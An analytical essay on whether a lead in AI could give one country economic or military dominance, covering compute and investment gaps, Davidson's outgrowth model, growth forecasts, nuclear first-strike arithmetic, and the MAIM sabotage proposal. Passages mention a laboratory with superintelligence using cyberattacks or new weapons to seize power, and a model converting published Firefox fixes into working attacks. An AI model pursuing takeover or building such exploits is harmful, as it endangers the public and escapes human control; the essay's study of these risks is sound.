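The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. Segal puts the American share of the world's performance in AI chip clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, counts by owner instead of location, and estimates in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk, although the count does not distinguish small ones from large ones.

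Countries need chips to run models as well as to train them. If two countries had equally good models and one had seven times the computing power, it could run about seven times as many copies. A lead in chips also lasts longer than a lead in models, because a country can sometimes download a rival's model but has to build its own data centres.

Chinese developers have partly made up for their lack of chips by using the ones they have efficiently. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5 in CAISI's tests. Epoch AI roughly estimates that V4 Pro was trained with about a seventh of the computing used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. The US government has tried to widen the gap in chips by restricting exports, and in late 2026 it tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu, the company behind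 Z.ai's models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

The imbalance in investment is even greater. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Chinese state investment funds narrow the difference. Stanford HAI estimates that they put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, too little to close the gap, though recent amounts may have been higher. So far, the extra American money has bought a lead of several months in models and a much bigger lead in the capacity to run them.

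China is ahead in energy infrastructure and factories. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and large data centres need a lot of power. Companies in China also installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, and about nine times as many as companies in the United States. Many of these robots repeat a fixed set of movements and contain little AI. But a country with modern factories and plenty of electricity may find it easier to use AI in manufacturing, including weapons production.

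### Does it matter more to invent first or to adopt widely?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a major technology through their whole economy, whoever invents it. Germany dominated the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because the United States trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and standard parts into one industry after another. He thinks AI is a similarly general technology that will take decades to have its full effect. He has also argued that China is better at inventing new technology than at spreading it, although its factories may be an exception, judging by the robot figures.

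If Ding is right, a lead of seven months in the best models matters little, because businesses and armies take far longer than that to adopt them. According to Segal, countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that using AI throughout their economies will matter as much as inventing it. He doubts that this strategy will work if models become able to improve themselves, in which case these countries might never catch up.

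The disagreement is largely about whether adopting AI will keep depending on people. American industry needed decades to train its engineers. An AI that could do an engineer's work could redesign a factory or write an army's software, and adoption would then depend more on chips, machines and permission to use them. The country with the best models and the most chips would have a much greater advantage. Today's systems still leave much of this work to people, which gives rivals time to catch up. Critics of the idea that one country could outgrow all the others also often point to this reliance on people.

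Invention may matter more in security, where even a short-lived surprise can be useful. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that AI discoveries will spread quickly to America's rivals, but that Washington has a short window to turn them into defences and weapons. It calls for a "conversion machine", meaning the institutional capacity to assess breakthroughs and build on them before rivals do. *Superpowers and AGI*, from CNAS, another Washington research institute, considers how either government might lose influence as well as gain it.

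The window is useful only to a country that acts quickly, because a model behind the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. The best American model may be better at finding security flaws, but that does not protect anyone who hasn't received the update. China's models could therefore still pose some threat even if the gap grew.

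Governments may also feel pressure from a rival however large their measured lead is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans confuse the capability gap with other supposed Chinese advantages, many of which have little to do with the best models. If she is right, pressure to match rivals could keep shaping American policy long after those rivals had fallen behind.

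### Whose lead is it?

Most of the American lead belongs to private companies. According to Stanford HAI, the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, about 7 per cent of what private investors put in during 2025 alone. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the leading models, and their staff understand these models better than officials do. By contrast, the government paid for and owned nuclear weapons from the start.

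A government cannot freely use its country's lead in AI unless the companies that build the models cooperate. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. Segal sees the label as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms. A company that can refuse its government constrains what the government can do, but only weakly if the government can turn to a competitor with a similar model or force the company to comply.

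A private company could also carry out the kind of coup that *The Manhattan Trap* warns about. Segal thinks a laboratory with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or build new weapons to seize power.

China's government has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the flow of technology from civilian companies to the armed forces. Chinese companies are private or partly private too, but the government has more ways to direct them and depends less on any one of them. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

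China's government does not fully control the country's open models, because it can't recall them once people have downloaded them. Any country with enough chips can run the best ones. A third country could therefore be only months behind the United States in the quality of the models it uses, even if it has never trained one.

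## Could an AI lead let one country outgrow the others?

In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described how a country whose AI models were only a few months ahead might outgrow all the others, until it produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He calls the argument speculative and raises several objections to it, one of which he thinks may be strong enough to defeat it.

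### How output could create labour

A country can spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy more people. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, machines have always needed human labour alongside them, so extra machines eventually add very little. A mill owner who buys a second loom for each weaver gets more cloth, but buying a tenth adds almost none.

AI that could do all mental work would remove only part of this limit, because people would still have to lay cables and assemble chips. If robots could do the physical work too, a country could buy more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both would roughly double output, so reinvestment alone would make growth fast but steady. Growth could then accelerate if some of the artificial workers did research, because their inventions would make later machines cheaper or better, and each doubling of the economy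 would take less time than the last.

Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep their relative size, but accelerating growth favours the larger one. Davidson shows this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and the constant k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. A country's growth rate is then k times its current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. The table shows two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1, with k set at 0.02.

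| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio | Growth rates at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4% and 2% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 20% and 3.3% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 | 100% and 3.8% |

The smaller country is on the same path as the larger one but 25 years behind, and that delay matters more as growth speeds up. Davidson gives an example that starts from today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, at which a country with an economy 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

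The equation assumes that the two countries do not trade or copy each other's technology. It also cannot hold indefinitely, because it gives the larger country infinite output in year 25. Real growth would slow when it reached a limit on energy, materials or technology. For the argument to work, the leader only has to get far enough ahead before then. Davidson thinks this would require output to double every couple of years, whereas countries have recently taken about thirty years.

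### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The first difficulty Davidson considers is trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would in effect be a single economy three times as large, and by the same equation they would outgrow the United States. A country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. Above that level, it could stop trading and still outgrow the others, which would put it in a strong position to demand favourable terms.

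Davidson thinks an AI lead might take the United States over this threshold. He compares the possible growth with that of industrial Britain, whose share of world output rose about eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which would take the American share of world output from a quarter to about 73 per cent. The same relative growth would take China's share from a fifth to two thirds.

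The comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and for more than half of that time it had no steam engines. Its share never came close to half, and by 1900 it was falling as Germany and the United States industrialised with methods that British engineers had pioneered.

A group of allies could reach the threshold without any such rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output. But the leading government would still have to keep its partners satisfied. Australia accounts for about 1.5 percentage points of that total, so the group would lose its majority if even Australia left.

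### Suppliers, copying and breakaway groups

No country makes everything it needs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A United States with 60 per cent of world output would keep that share, and if its economy was doubling every year, its output would recover in less than two years. It could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

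This assumes that the break would hurt everyone equally. If American output fell by two-thirds while output elsewhere fell by half, the United States would produce only half of the world's output, not a majority. It is hard to say who would lose more, since the United States would lose access to ASML's machines and other countries would lose access to American AI.

Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously. The leader has to invent new technology, while followers can copy it, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. The leader would also find it difficult to keep its technology secret. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on a problem, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar models much easier to build. Robots are hard to keep secret too, because anyone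 who buys one can take it apart to see how it works.

American companies would also have good reasons to spread the technology. They would have plenty of artificial mental labour to sell, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to make robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. The American and German companies would both profit from each deal, and neither would have any reason to care that it helped the rest of the world catch up. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made Americans richer, and foreign customers might then buy Chinese AI instead.

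Copying might still be too slow. Suppose AI made invention a hundred times faster in the leading country, while foreign engineers working without it needed a year to learn how to make a new product. By the time they succeeded, the leader would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. But foreign engineers with their own AI could copy faster too, and reproducing a working device is usually easier than inventing one. Much would depend on whether other countries could use good AI in the months when growth took off. They can now rent American models or download Chinese ones that are only a few months behind.

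Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip export restrictions to keep authoritarian countries behind, though a group that had seized power at home might also attempt it. He is unsure whether diffusion would stop the United States, or a group it led, from passing 90 per cent of world output.

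The last objection Davidson considers is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to take the first step. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a national government could forbid part of its economy to break away. The second reply seems sound, but it requires a government with a lot of power over its richest companies and citizens.

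Davidson also considers unclaimed resources, especially in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60 per cent of world output might claim only 60 per cent of these resources, which would leave its share unchanged. But a country that had temporarily reached 90 per cent could claim 90 per cent of them, and so keep its advantage after others had caught up in technology.

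### What official and academic forecasts imply

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), written by the Council of Economic Advisers for the White House, asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence. In the first, industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The paper collects estimates of how much AI will add to output. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects 0.9 to 1.6 per cent after ten years in the United States, Goldman Sachs expects 7 per cent worldwide, and the highest estimate for the United States, by Aldasoro and colleagues, is 20 to 45 per cent.

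These figures are total gains over a decade, so even a 45 per cent gain adds less than four percentage points to growth each year. The council also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated in 2001 that if machines could do every human task, the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year. At that rate it would be about 41 times as large after ten years. The council agrees that such AI would cause explosive growth, but it leaves AGI out of its analysis, so its lower estimates do not contradict Davidson's argument.

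RAND has modelled cases between these extremes. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people to work and do research. In "Agent World", it can replace them, and companies can make more AI workers by buying more computing power. Sytsma ran a thousand simulations with different assumptions about, for instance, how much computing an AI worker needs. Without AI, the economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year. Tool World grew by 2.0 per cent. Agent World's median growth was 4.6 per cent, and its average was 5.8 per cent because a few extreme simulations raised it.

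By 2045, Agent World's output was on average 3.55 times Tool World's, though the median growth rates imply a ratio of about 1.7. In about 2 per cent of the simulations, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World, because its AI workers were inefficient and it had too little computing power to run many of them.

Sytsma models a single economy and leaves out trade, diffusion and conflict, but his figures and the council's can still give a rough idea of how big an advantage a country would need. If American output starts at a quarter of the world's, it has to triple relative to the rest of the world's output to reach half of the total. The table assumes that the United States gets the full benefit of AI in each scenario and other countries get none, which is very generous to the United States.

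| Scenario | American output, relative to keeping pace with the rest | American share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 7% over ten years | 1.07 times | 26% |
| Gain of 45% over ten years | 1.45 times | 33% |
| Agent World against Tool World, typical simulation | 1.7 times | 36% |
| Agent World against Tool World, average | 3.55 times | 54% |
| An eightfold rise, like Britain's | 8 times | 73% |

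The United States would not come near half of world output under any of the estimates for more limited AI. In Agent World it does so only on average, because extreme simulations raise the average, and only after twenty years in which no other country adopts the same technology.

The simulations suggest that an economic advantage could appear suddenly. The economy grew only slightly faster than Tool World when AI agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they made up more than 90 per cent, annual growth was at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World by 2045. A country could therefore lead in AI for years with little extra growth, then grow much faster once AI agents did nearly all its research. This result depends on Sytsma's assumption that AI agents can take over any human job. He also assumes that they are safe, and does not model the supply of electricity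 directly.

The council's own policy would make it harder for the United States to stay ahead. It wants the country to dominate by exporting its technology, and it welcomes the European Union's promise to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips and plans for large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. These exports may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those countries the means to grow. AI use has already spread widely, and by the council's figures the United States accounts for only 19 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic. The council advises the president, so it has an interest in presenting his export policy as a route to dominance, and it does not discuss how exports could narrow the American lead.

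### Weak links

Many economists doubt that growth will accelerate much in the next few decades, because the slowest tasks in production limit how much can be made. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, two of them spent writing software. If AI does those two hours of work instantly and for free, the same workers can make only about 2 per cent more. If it does 50 of the 100 hours, they can make twice as much. If it does 90, they can make ten times as much, and if it does 99, a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

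Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), give the leading version of this view in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They found that in the United States, machines' productivity within individual tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of their talk at Princeton, automation accounts for about half of past growth. But the tasks people still do are weak links that limit output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed "the vast majority of the weak links".

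Their forecasts vary greatly with how fast that happens. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports one result in which AI makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for.

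In other models, explosive growth is also possible, but its timing is uncertain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and colleagues that includes bottlenecks and still allows runaway growth if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using AI generates data that makes further automation easier. This eventually produces explosive growth, but machines take a long time to take over nearly all tasks.

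Physical work may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Reasoning is often easier to automate than movements any child can make, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a model in which human labour remains necessary, however much computing power a country has, if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. This result follows directly from the model's assumptions, and nobody has shown that such a task exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could at first direct human workers, while the enormous rewards for automating manual labour drew money and research into robots. It predicts that this stage would be fairly gradual.

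A gradual start to this growth would favour the countries that are behind. Suppose the United States owns a quarter of the world's factories and machines, and robots let it double them every year. A seven-month head start, about the length of its recent lead in AI models, would raise its share to a third if other countries added none in that time. To reach half in seven months, it would have to double its factories and machines about every four and a half months. Davidson estimates that the doubling time would be about a year soon after AGI, though later improvements in AI could shorten it.

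Weak links might limit military production less than they limit total output. Much of a rich country's output is services such as health care and teaching, where people may remain essential for a long time. *Data-Driven Automation* finds that a small core of fully automated industries could grow much faster than the rest of the economy. If that core made drones, chips and missiles, a country could gain a large military advantage even if its total output grew only modestly.

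### From output to power

A very large economy does not make a country powerful if its government can't use what the economy produces. China's economy was several times the size of Britain's when the two went to war in 1839, and China lost. Its government taxed lightly and had little money for its forces, and its ships were no match for British steamers. Britain took Hong Kong and forced China to open more ports to trade.

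A government can convert wealth into force quickly once it decides to, as the United States did in the Second World War. The country had been the world's largest economy for decades, but in 1939 its army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers. By 1945 the army had more than eight million. American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft during the war, roughly four times as many as Japan's. Converting the economy took several years and the work of millions of people. If AI systems ran the factories, it might take much less time and labor, and rivals would have less warning.

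Nuclear weapons let a country with a small economy resist one with a much larger economy. The American economy is already more than ten times as large as Russia's and about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either of them. Further growth would change this only if the United States used it to build weapons or defences that made a nuclear attack on it ineffective.

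A large economy can also give a government political influence, because other countries want access to its market. That influence is strongest when they have nowhere else to sell. In 2020 Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and China responded by restricting imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods. Australia found other buyers for much of the goods it could no longer sell to China and did not back down, and China lifted most of the restrictions within four years. If one country bought most of what the world produced, a government in Australia's position would find it much harder to hold out.

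The leading country would have less to fear from foreign sanctions, and its government would feel less need to keep up with rivals that were falling further behind. But while it was pulling away, it would still depend on foreign factories and suppliers, which would give other governments some influence over it.

The leading country's citizens could also still move themselves or their money to smaller countries. Switzerland produces less than 1 per cent of the world's output, and for generations people from countries with much larger economies have hidden money there. But a small country may not be able to protect them from their own government. In 2009, under threat of prosecution in the United States, the Swiss bank UBS paid $780 million and gave the government the names of some of its American clients.

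## Could an AI lead defeat other states' military deterrents?

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle for a country that hopes to turn an AI lead into dominance. However large its economy, it could lose its biggest cities within an hour of attacking a nuclear-armed rival. To prevent this, it would have to defeat the rival's ability to retaliate (its second-strike capability). Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about this problem in Foreign Affairs in 2025. They doubt AI will solve it unless progress is very sudden. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could try to destroy every weapon before launch (a "splendid first strike"), cut the rival's leaders off from their nuclear forces, or shoot down the missiles the rival fired back. A serious attempt would probably combine all three.

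### How close to perfect must a first strike be?

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is p^100. The table also covers a country with only 20 launchers, and an attacker whose defences stop nine in ten of the missiles fired back.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives | Chance that nothing gets through from 100, with missile defence |
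|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% | 99% |

Even if an attack destroyed 95 of every 100 launchers, an attacker without missile defence would have less than a 1% chance of escaping retaliation. Small arsenals are much easier to eliminate, so an AI lead could threaten North Korea's deterrent long before it threatened Russia's.

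Real failures would be correlated. If the defender had learned to imitate the sound of its own submarines, for example, the attacker might lose track of all of them at once. So an attacker could have a good chance of destroying every weapon but also a small risk of retaliation from nearly the whole arsenal. It could not measure that risk beforehand, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force.

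Strategists disagree about how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. In the classic academic view, a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other nine-tenths gains the attacker nothing. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy thinks this is a political question that technology can't settle. A leader who believes that war is coming anyway may accept much worse odds than a leader at peace would.

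### Submarines, trucks and silos

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. An attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol at the same moment, in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

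AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many instruments, such as sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that can detect a wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes adding satellite lasers, which can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Pimpale concedes that satellites would detect a submarine only intermittently, and that following one continuously would require underwater drones that are much better at operating on their own than today's. Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could build enough of them. Most drones have little endurance and can't communicate covertly over long distances, and the defender could sabotage those near its coast or distract them with recordings of submarine noise.

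The United States once came fairly close to solving this problem. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that for some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at trailing submarines, but disputes that it was ever good enough for a splendid first strike. The advantage faded as the Soviets built quieter submarines.

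China and Russia also keep missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Satellites and drones now collect more images than human analysts can examine, and AI is already good at sorting through such material. An attacker wouldn't need the exact location of each truck, because it could bombard a small enough area with nuclear warheads. But the defender can respond without advanced AI by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

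Missile silos can't move, so they rely on reinforced concrete for protection. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. At 90 per cent, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, two per silo would have a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200, and three per silo would have an 82 per cent chance. The defender might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, but Pimpale notes that a submarine can fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

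That improvement in accuracy happened before today's AI. It is good evidence that technology can erode a deterrent, but weaker evidence about weapons that an attacker has to find first. In the 2019 exchange *New Era or New Error?*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for their claim as it applies to America's missile submarines. Lieber and Press expect the strongest nuclear powers to be able to protect their arsenals and weaker ones to struggle.

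AI may also help the side that is hiding. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), at RAND, list hiding versus finding as one of four contests in war that AI could reshape. Edward Geist, a member of the group, has argued that AI may improve deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. If he is right, an attacker with excellent sensors might have less reason to trust its data, even as it collects more.

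### Could AI make missile defence affordable?

Missile defences have to work in less than half an hour, the usual flight time for a missile between the United States and Russia or China. Attackers can send cheap decoys alongside the warheads, and each decoy may use up an expensive interceptor. Winter-Levy cites talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's.

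Pimpale thinks AI could undermine deterrence by making weapons cheaper. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender could outbuild the attacker. A country with these cheaper interceptors could then strike first and rely on them to stop the few missiles its rival had left.

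But that example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, and Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. That would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, before counting decoys or misses. Even a tenfold fall is ambitious. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads are about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of what they were, so reaching a tenth would also require production costs to fall by at least two-thirds. Pimpale argues that many production costs are really for engineering and testing, and that an instrument selling for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. His forecast is possible, but nobody has yet cut the cost of a major weapon in this way.

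Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it claims can travel thousands of miles, and a desperate government could smuggle a bomb into a port.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent, and the hardest to assess. AI models can already find serious flaws in ordinary software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. He thinks such a tool could delay an early-warning system or make its operators doubt it, though he considers outright hacking unlikely. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can break into a nuclear command network.

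The American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, from satellites that detect the heat of a launch to airborne command posts. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Governments can also keep crucial equipment off the internet, but this does not protect it completely. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, reached computers cut off from the internet at Iran's Natanz uranium plant and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. But the plant soon recovered, and an attack on nuclear command would have to work everywhere at once.

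Hackers can't test their malware on the target's real network without risking discovery, and the target might mistake discovered malware for the start of a nuclear attack. They would have to test it on a model of the network instead, and the network's details are secret. AI could also help the defenders find and repair flaws in their network.

A cyberattack might be more useful for gaining time. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine's forces had other ways to communicate and fought on, but in a nuclear attack an hour of confusion might give the attacker enough time to find and destroy some missing launchers. Even then, a country's forces may still retaliate if they can't reach their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has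 been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Autonomous weapons between states

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The others depend on conventional forces or on a nuclear-armed ally, and an AI lead could overcome their defences much sooner than those of nuclear states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect automated factories and huge, coordinated drone swarms to let the leading country disarm its opponents cheaply. This is a prediction, and no army has yet fought this way.

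In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small, cheap drones that its agents had smuggled in on trucks. Human pilots flew the drones remotely, with some help from AI. By American estimates, they hit as many as 20 warplanes, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The attack damaged part of Russia's nuclear force, but most of its bombers survived and its missiles and submarines were untouched. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a more extreme attack in which tiny drones jam the launch mechanisms of missiles. He expects that even this would leave the victim with dozens of usable warheads.

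Winter-Levy notes that the United States had far better technology than the Vietnamese communists and the Taliban and lost to both. But a war fought by autonomous machines might go differently. The deaths of more than 58,000 Americans in Vietnam helped turn voters against the war, whereas an army of machines might occupy a country for decades without such losses. The same machines could also police the leading country's own streets. Building them would still require factories, however, and a country a few months behind in AI but ahead in manufacturing, as China might be, could field more drones of slightly lower quality.

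### Who would adapt faster?

Whether AI breaks nuclear deterrence may depend more on how quickly the defender can respond than on how capable AI becomes. Major weapons take a long time to build or modify. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, America's next missile submarine, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If an enemy's technology advanced much faster than usual in that time, a new submarine might already be vulnerable when it first went to sea.

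The attacker would face delays too, because it would have to build and test its satellites, drones and interceptors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research least where experiments are slow or expensive, and testing whether submarines can be tracked across an ocean is that kind of experiment. Geist suggests that some of the problems involved may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI to compute.

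Rivals could watch much of this construction and prepare for it, but they might not notice an improvement in software. If AI suddenly let American analysts find China's mobile launchers in images they already had, China might still believe the launchers were safe. Winter-Levy thinks such a hidden breakthrough could create a dangerous period in which one side was vulnerable without knowing it.

The leading country would then have to decide whether to act. Lalwani imagines advisers telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons, relying on a system that nobody had tested in war. The risk of being wrong would probably deter most leaders, at least in peacetime. But the country could benefit without attacking. If its rivals believed that it could disarm them,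 it could demand concessions, and its government would have little left to fear from abroad.

### Why rivals might act early

A government that feared losing its deterrent could act before it had proof, by building more warheads, scattering them, or allowing lower-ranking officers to launch them. Each step makes a disarming attack harder but an accident more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously, and would move closer to launching at a moment's notice. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A country that was falling behind in AI would be the most tempted to let machines make decisions that could cause escalation, even though its AI systems might be the worst.

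*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, includes a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. The strike succeeds with probability π, and success is worth V to the attacker. If it fails, the attacker suffers D, the damage from nuclear war. The attacker also loses I whether or not the strike succeeds. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

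Suppose an attacker would lose 100 units in a nuclear war and 1 unit by carrying out the strike itself. If the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is 0.6, 37 or 90 per cent, as in the earlier table, the gain from success would have to be about 17,000, 176 or 12 units respectively for the strike to be worthwhile. Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99.9 per cent therefore reduces the required gain by a factor of more than 1,000.

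The model treats the AGI race differently by assuming that whoever comes second will be completely dominated and unable to retaliate. Waiting therefore offers no safety, and both sides rush ahead. But whether the loser could still retaliate is disputed. A country that lost the race but kept a working nuclear arsenal would be much safer than the model assumes, and would have less reason to take desperate risks.

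### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that fear of a rival's AI could help keep the peace. States would threaten to sabotage any project that looked likely to give one country sole control of superintelligence. If everyone expected such a project to fail, nobody would gain by starting one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

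The sabotage could begin with hacking a data centre or corrupting a training run. If that failed, a state might covertly cut power lines and eventually fire missiles. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that today's AI projects are easy targets because their data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, their security is poor, and they depend on a fragile supply of chips. Whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop the project first, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage.

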